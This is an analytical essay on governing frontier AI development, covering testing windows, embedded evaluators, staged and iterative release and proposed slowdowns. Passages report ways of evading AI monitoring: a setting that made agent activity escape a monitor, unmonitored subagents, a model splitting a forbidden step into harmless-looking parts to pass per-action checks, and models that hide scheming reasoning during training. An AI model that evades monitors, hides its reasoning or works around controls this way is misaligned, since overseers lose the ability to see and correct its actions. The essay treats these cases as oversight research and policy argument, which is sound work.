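Governments could regulate training itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation in November. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) would strengthen existing practices. The other two would limit how fast developers may advance, in particular through "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving their successors. These limits would apply before a dangerous model existed, when changing course is easiest.

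Limits on the speed of AI progress would also be hard to apply because regulators would need a way to measure that speed, and Anthropic has struggled to define a doubling of the rate of progress even for its own use. Regulators would have to act on forecasts, with less information than the company has. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

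The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much force. He argues that a company could fairly easily meet the letter of a risk-report rule, and that the main developers already test before release. He also agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and mostly leave states free to go further. A leaked earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to Calvin.

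Regulators could guarantee outside testers a minimum period with each important model. Testers have complained of getting days instead of weeks. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a bottleneck test takes up to about two weeks, and METR's evaluations usually take about as long. A two-week minimum for models near a threshold would therefore match the time the work seems to need.

A two-week wait would probably harm a developer's business only slightly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra nearly two months after shelving it, with no obvious harm to its business. The harm would be greater for a company that waited alone, which is an argument for requiring the wait by law. A developer could also give testers a late checkpoint and have them repeat only the most important tests on the finished model. For small updates, a quick comparison with the previous version would often be enough, and a uniform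 two-week wait would waste the time of testers, who are scarce.

A fixed period can also be too short. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six. Charnock and colleagues suggest a flexible period that ends when the testers have answered agreed questions, with an upper limit to control costs. They concede that testers and developers may disagree about when a question is answered.

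Changes in risk could also trigger evaluations. Charnock and colleagues list events that might make an earlier assessment outdated, including a major increase in ability, more computation at run time, access to new tools, looser permissions for agents, and the failure of a safeguard. This approach puts effort where it is most useful, but most of these events are visible only inside the company, so outsiders depend on the company to report them, as they do with Anthropic's extra analyses. Some triggers, such as a serious incident, come too late for a new evaluation to prevent the harm.

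### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments address this dependence by placing independent evaluators inside the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Other industries have long done this. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and that federal examiners are permanently present at the largest American banks.

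In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing one setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from another source, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR also found that a bug had left subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored. METR said the setting problem would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An outside team testing the finished model through a programming interface would almost certainly have missed both faults.

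Embedded evaluators can also test a model during training, which may reveal things that a later test can't. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo Research's work on scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. The finished model may then show no signs of scheming even though an earlier checkpoint did. The Collingridge dilemma assumes that knowledge only grows with time, but here some of the evidence is lost unless somebody has tested or saved the earlier checkpoints.

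Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and take unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to the government. They compare this with cheaper arrangements:

- **Occasional visits** are easy to set up, but a company may invite evaluators when it expects a good result.
- **Scheduled visits** allow comparisons over time, but they give staff a chance to prepare.
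- **Unannounced visits** show normal conditions, but the company might have to pause a large training run at short notice.

Keeping evaluators at a company permanently avoids most of these problems but costs more. Evaluators may pick up trade secrets by accident, though companies can limit their access and bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. Courts can also obtain what evaluators learn. A judge ordered Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may lose some independence, so Charnock et al. want outside colleagues to review their findings.

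The most serious problem is probably the shortage of qualified people. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluation organisations to move staff away from pre-release tests and research, at least at first. If so, embedded work at a few companies could delay tests of other companies' models or make them less thorough. They think demand will eventually attract more evaluators, which seems likely, but training them will take time.

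### The promises of September 2026

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

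According to Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to users' data, legal matters and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in a few categories agreed in advance. On paper, this is close to the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues, who also want evaluators to have editorial control and developers to have only a narrow right to redact.

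In practice, thezvi argues, the companies let evaluators in but don't show them everything an employee would see, because protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and awkward. The excluded categories partly support him, since an employee on the right team would know a model's architecture. The exclusion may not matter much for a review of agent monitoring, but it could matter more to someone checking how much effective compute a model had used.

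OpenAI has publicly committed to less. Punto Informatico reports only that the company will let third parties evaluate its models. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took place in July and August, before Altman's promise. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

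Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, and Amodei says he hopes to formalise such steps over time. It should inform outsiders much earlier than a pre-release test does, but it doesn't give them the power to act, because under the Responsible Scaling Policy the chief executive and one other officer still make the final decision about developing and releasing a model.

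## Does releasing models in steps escape the dilemma?

A company that finds a fault in a released model has found it too late for that model, but usually early enough to fix it in the next one, which may still be a plan or a half-trained checkpoint and is therefore easy to change. Developers who release a new model every few weeks or months, and use what they learn from each one to make the next, call this iterative deployment or iterative release.

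According to this argument, releasing models in steps addresses both halves of the dilemma. A developer that tests a small or unfinished model has to extrapolate, and learns nothing about how people will use the finished one. A predecessor provides better evidence because it is a finished model with all its tools and may have millions of users. Correction is easier because customers move to new versions anyway, so the company can train a fault out of the next version without taking anything away from them. The company's knowledge keeps growing, while each new model starts out as easy to change as the last one did. The dilemma would then apply to each version but not to the series.

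If this is right, a developer that released models less often would learn less and might end up less safe. OpenAI has come close to that conclusion, although it started out much more cautious.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the model for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, and published a much smaller version instead. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls this an experiment and says that the company will discuss its strategy again in six months. That May, OpenAI called the approach staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually so that people could assess each one and its effects before the next came out.

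| Month in 2019 | Size published | What came with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper, but not the training data |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and private access to the larger ones for partners |
| August | 774 million | A first full report, and a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, and software for detecting GPT-2's text |

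Between stages of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible abusers into amateurs, moderately skilled programmers and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to understand little about the technology.

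Four universities and research centres studied the larger versions in private. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In August OpenAI thought a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful, but the one it published in November caught only about 95% of the largest model's output. OpenAI still released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

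This staged release was careful, but it was only a weak test of learning in steps. All four versions already existed, so what OpenAI learned could affect whether it published them but not how it trained them. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that they could hardly observe the most skilled attackers, so the monitoring mainly covered people less able to do harm.

The last decision also mattered much less by the time OpenAI made it. By August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. One group of students published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing its plan partly to show others a complete staged release.

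Releasing the model in steps did give OpenAI nine months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, says that OpenAI hoped to use the delay to check the model for bias and prepare for misuse, while the public got used to such systems. For later models, the survey proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Otherwise, auditors might fear losing their access if they published unflattering findings. Outside testers still have this fear.

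### From holding back to releasing in order to learn

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020, selling access through a programming interface instead of publishing the weights. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) explained that it could not predict how people would use the model and wanted to be able to adjust access if they used it harmfully. A year before GPT-3, Solaiman and colleagues had listed easy-to-use public interfaces for generating text as a substantial threat, because they would help unskilled abusers. OpenAI responded to this threat by running the interface itself and monitoring its use. It later worked with Microsoft to cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if they had been running their own copies.

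By 2023 OpenAI was also arguing that society must have time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute more to the discussion once they have used it. OpenAI's fullest version of the argument, *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), contrasts two views of how AI will develop. In the first, very powerful AI arrives in one sudden jump, and developers can only practise for it, by treating today's models with far more caution than they seem to need. In the second, it is one point in a long series of improving systems, so developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it had held the first view when it withheld GPT-2 and now held the second.

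Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a main contributor to the GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the statement favoured releasing models unless OpenAI had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2019 documents mostly support him on the history. OpenAI is right that it simply withheld the model in February, but over the next nine months it used findings from smaller versions to decide about larger ones, a method it now presents as new.

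The charge about the burden of proof is harder to settle. In 2019 a lack of evidence also ended in release, though only after a long wait. The 2025 statement includes promises to test throughout training, to act before risks fully materialise and to restrict some future models to trusted users. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called it a strong document given its assumptions, several of which he strongly disagreed with. The most important assumption here is that successive models are similar enough for people to learn about each one from the one before.

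### What Collingridge recommended

Releasing models in steps resembles the approach Collingridge favoured. He was strongly influenced by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small changes to the status quo, with the people affected taking part and adjusting to one another. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge wanted societies to avoid decisions that they could not take in small steps. His other remedies were to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small units over a few large ones, and to keep decisions corrigible, so that a mistake makes little difference to the final result.

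He also listed the traits of technologies that are hard to correct, and applied them to prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Large scale can make such projects cheaper to run, but it also makes mistakes slow and expensive to fix.

| Mark of inflexibility | One version of a model | The AI industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long lead time | Weeks or months to retrain, longer to start again from pretraining | Often years to plan, build and power a data centre |
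| Large units | One pretraining run can occupy more than 100,000 chips | A few companies own most of the largest sites |
| Heavy capital | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more for the most capable models, by OpenAI's 2024 estimate | About $725 billion planned by four companies for 2026 |
| Special infrastructure | Runs on data centres that the company already has | Depends on specialised chips and very large power supplies |

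A single version does fairly well by these standards, especially if the company corrects it through post-training. A new pretraining run is a much larger unit, and a mistake in it costs much more. This suggests that iterative release works best for faults that post-training can fix, such as flattery or weak refusals, and less well for abilities that come from pretraining.

The industry does badly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Collingridge described a trap, the hedging circle, that could apply here. Energy planners expected demand to grow and feared running short, so they built plenty of capacity. Consumers used more because supply was plentiful, which made the forecast look correct. AI companies also fear running short of capacity, and they offer free and cheap services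 that encourage people to build AI into their work. The resulting demand will look like proof that the data centres were needed.

The comparison with power stations is limited because a data centre can run any model, including a safer one, as well as safety tests. The investment doesn't tie a company to a particular design, but it does create pressure to earn a return, and so to sell models of some kind quickly. Competition adds to this pressure, and Collingridge thought competition also narrows rivals' options and makes them less able to criticise the technology they share.

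Releasing models in steps provides the flexibility that Collingridge wanted only if lessons carry over to the next model, the steps are small, the company can undo a step, and findings arrive before the next commitment.

### Do lessons carry over?

GPT-2's versions are unusually easy to compare because they differed mainly in size. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so someone who knew the first two scores could have made a decent guess at the third. Solaiman and colleagues also compared the largest version with the next largest, which was about half its size, for bias. They found no statistically significant differences on gender, race or religion, but the largest was more receptive to a language that doesn't use the Latin alphabet.

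Successive generations of models differ in behaviour as well as size. OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for ways round restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI explains that the model got past a check on individual actions by splitting a forbidden step into parts that each looked acceptable. The company had designed many of its controls around single actions, which suited models that gave up easily.

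OpenAI did learn from these failures. It built tests from them, and improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. When the company replayed old situations with the new safeguards, it caught considerably more misconduct and judged everything it missed to be minor. But both results concern the same model. They show that a developer can learn about a model by using it, which few people doubt. They don't show how much the next model will have in common with it. OpenAI conceded in a 2025 statement that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

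Tests probably carry over best from one model to the next. A developer can run an old test on a new model in an afternoon, and a failure is informative even if the model has changed a great deal. Reassurance carries over much less well, because a clean record is evidence mainly about the model that produced it.

### Are the steps small?

Each stage of GPT-2's release roughly doubled or tripled the number of parameters. The full-size GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as the original GPT, and OpenAI had trained it on more than ten times as much data. The public therefore saw a large increase in small steps, but OpenAI had made the whole increase at once, before anyone outside knew about it. Staging a release does little about the dangers of a model that is still inside the company.

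Training models more often is a better way to keep steps small. If an ability doubles every four months, a company that produces one model a year takes eightfold steps, while one that produces a model every seven weeks takes steps of about 1.3-fold. Small steps make it more likely that the next model resembles the last one, and that a new danger first appears in a mild form.

Frequent releases don't give anyone more time, however. When a new model comes out every seven weeks, the developer has a smaller change to understand each time but much less time to understand it. The public still gets a year to adjust to an eightfold gain, however often models are released. If the doubling time fell to two months, each seven-week step would be a 1.7-fold gain, and the only ways to make it smaller would be to release even more often or to progress more slowly. Release schedules can't change the ratio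 of progress to learning time, because that depends on the speed of research.

Outsiders also need a way to measure how big a step is. In early December, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as an aid to pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A common measure like this would be useful, but it leaves out what post-training and tools add. In earlier studies of smaller models, the closely related pretraining loss was also often a poor guide to particular abilities. A company could therefore release a model that is only slightly better than its last one on perplexity but much better at hacking.

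### Can a company undo a step?

Releasing a model in steps mostly escapes the dilemma if the model stays on the company's own service, as the rollbacks and suspensions of 2025 and 2026 showed. It does not if the company publishes the weights, as OpenAI did at every stage of GPT-2's release. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that they could no longer rely on secrecy once they had described GPT-2 and released the smallest version, because determined people could replicate the rest.

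The same problem affects models whose weights are never published, in a weaker form. A release shows rivals what is possible and gives them outputs to train on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) compares this to drafting in cycling, where riders save energy by following the leader. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without this advantage. An American company can quickly switch off a model it has released, but its competitors keep what they have learned from it.

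OpenAI leaves a drawback out of its argument for iterative release. Each step teaches the developer about safety, but it also helps less careful developers reach the same ability sooner. Whether that is bad depends on who the followers are. If they were about to get there anyway, the developer has lost little.

### Do findings arrive before the next commitment?

The evidence is worst on this condition. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, and found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. By November, releases were coming in clusters. On the 19th, Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google alone had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a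 site hostile to AI regulation.

The times that learning has actually taken look long beside this.

| Event | Length |
| --- | --- |
| A METR evaluation of one model | At least one to two weeks |
| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | About seven weeks |
| Time between GPT-2's stages in 2019 | About three months |
| Time before Anthropic found the January 2026 incident involving an early Claude Opus 4.6 | About seven months |

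A quick evaluation fits easily into seven weeks, but a discovery like the one in the last row takes so long that about four leaders would typically have been replaced by then.

The seven weeks describe a race between companies, though, and a model that loses the lead stays on sale and goes on producing evidence. Being overtaken doesn't commit a company to anything. The date when it starts its next model matters more. Anthropic, for example, had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 19 November and had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model that same month. On that schedule, outside use of Fable 5.2 could hardly have influenced the pretraining. Anthropic then postponed the start to January, which gives it some weeks of evidence it would not otherwise have had.

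A defender of iterative release could reply that relevant evidence had been building up since June, when Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic can still use later findings in post-training. Both points are fair, but they imply that a pretraining run can use only lessons from a model at least one version older than the latest, and that newer lessons can affect only the later, more easily changed part of development. This is acceptable if post-training and filters can contain the model's dangerous abilities. The condition fails almost completely for data centres, because companies commit to them long before they know anything about the models that will run there.

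### Could the cycle make the dilemma worse?

Some critics think that rapid release leaves society less able to correct AI than a slower approach would. One reason is that competition shortens the time between releases. A developer that spends seven weeks studying a new model before building on it can expect to lose the lead. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors can therefore determine a company's timetable even when it has a sensible release plan.

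Defenders can answer that close competition also keeps steps small, since a new leader is usually only slightly better than a model people have already been using. Companies also learn from one another's accidents, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack. The penalty for waiting may also be smaller than companies fear. In a newsletter post, Parekh (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked other parts of the announcement, but they evidently didn't panic. None of this gives a company more time to study its newest model, so the objection is still fairly strong.

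The critics' second worry is that dependence accumulates. Within months of GPT-2's first release, people had built it into a code-completion tool, writing aids, games and chatbots. Solaiman and colleagues counted this variety as a reason for confidence in releasing the larger versions. These uses were good evidence of benefit, but they also began to entrench the technology. OpenAI values iterative release partly because it gives society time to adapt, but a technology becomes hard to remove because people have adapted to it. As people adapt to each version, the next becomes easier to sell and the series becomes harder to give up.

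The reply is that people adapt to AI by building defences as well as by becoming dependent on it. In its 2024 comment OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models so that they could improve their security, and compared this to warning software makers about a flaw before publishing it. Keeping AI secret until it was very powerful would have left everyone unprepared at once. Gradual release probably does produce a better-defended society than sudden release, but also one that would find it harder to reverse course. Someone who thinks that society should never want to go back will gladly accept that in exchange for better defences. Collingridge, however, thought that public debate should continue even about entrenched technologies, and that it might sometimes require people to reverse deep commitments.

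A bigger difficulty is that the most dangerous model may be able to do something that no earlier model could. People can learn by trial and error only from errors they survive, and a record of minor incidents is little help in predicting the effects of a new ability. The obvious example is a model that can build its own successor without human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The speed of the next step, which now depends mainly on people, would then depend on the model, and a developer might have no time to learn from one version before another replaced it.

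OpenAI argues that it doesn't have to release every model in the same way. For risks that become unacceptable, its 2025 statement mentions testing in secure settings, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI also expects dangerous abilities to grow out of earlier ones, as they mostly have so far. The long-running model behaved in a new way, which supports the critics, but the new behaviour was an extension of ordinary persistence, which supports OpenAI. A small group of monitored staff found the behaviour before it did much damage. That would have been less likely if OpenAI had relied on earlier models' clean record and given everyone access at once.

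Collingridge's version of learning by trial and error had another safeguard. Genus and Stirling quote him as requiring co-ordination between interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto". In iterative release as companies practise it, users supply the evidence and the developer alone decides what it means. A neutral board overseeing staged release would have brought this somewhat closer to Collingridge's version, but no leading developer has set up a board with the power to stop a release.

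### The calls to slow down

In 2026 people inside the companies began to say that assessment could not keep pace with development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published that July, had 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. The signatories thought their employers could be close to automating AI research, and warned that AI might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One signatory commented that a slowdown would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

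In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Amodei had become convinced of this over the preceding months, as AI began to advance much faster from about the summer. His argument directly challenges OpenAI's 2025 case for iterative release, which held that developers could keep learning from each model. Amodei was saying that this learning had fallen behind. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still responded favourably.

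Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, came with a rule that Anthropic now applies to itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it in research that would make future models more capable, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compared such a wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

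This addresses the condition that iterative release meets least well, because it sets a fixed period between finishing one model and using it to work on the next. Fourteen days is about the length of one METR evaluation. That would be long enough to find a habit of cheating, but probably not a fault that shows up only in months of logs. The median leader stays in front for seven weeks, so a company that waited sixty to ninety days on its own would often fall behind before the wait ended. This is a good reason to make the wait a legal requirement for all companies.

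Much of the criticism concerns who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company he thinks is winning. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has nearly the opposite worry. Freedom Bunker quotes him complaining that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would hold the off switch, and that heavy rules would protect established companies from new ones. It is hard to satisfy both objections, because a regulator strong enough to take control from the companies would itself need supervision.

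Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and the United States to use the time to negotiate an international agreement with China. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Their disagreement is largely about how long it takes to learn what people need to know. If it takes months, waiting periods between models might be enough, but no release schedule could provide years of waiting with a competitor close behind.

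The most common objection is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's analysis finds this less likely than many people assume, because slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less to follow. If American companies delayed each release by another six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

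Holding models back longer before release would give testers more time, but ChinaTalk notes that it would not slow the growth of capabilities. It would also reduce the evidence that iterative release depends on. Staff would be using models the public had not seen, real-world findings would arrive six months later, and each release would be a larger step for the public. A legally required wait before a developer uses a model to help build its successor avoids most of this, because customers could keep using the model and reporting problems during the wait. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, though, two successive 90-day waits would use up nearly all of a six-to-seven-month lead.
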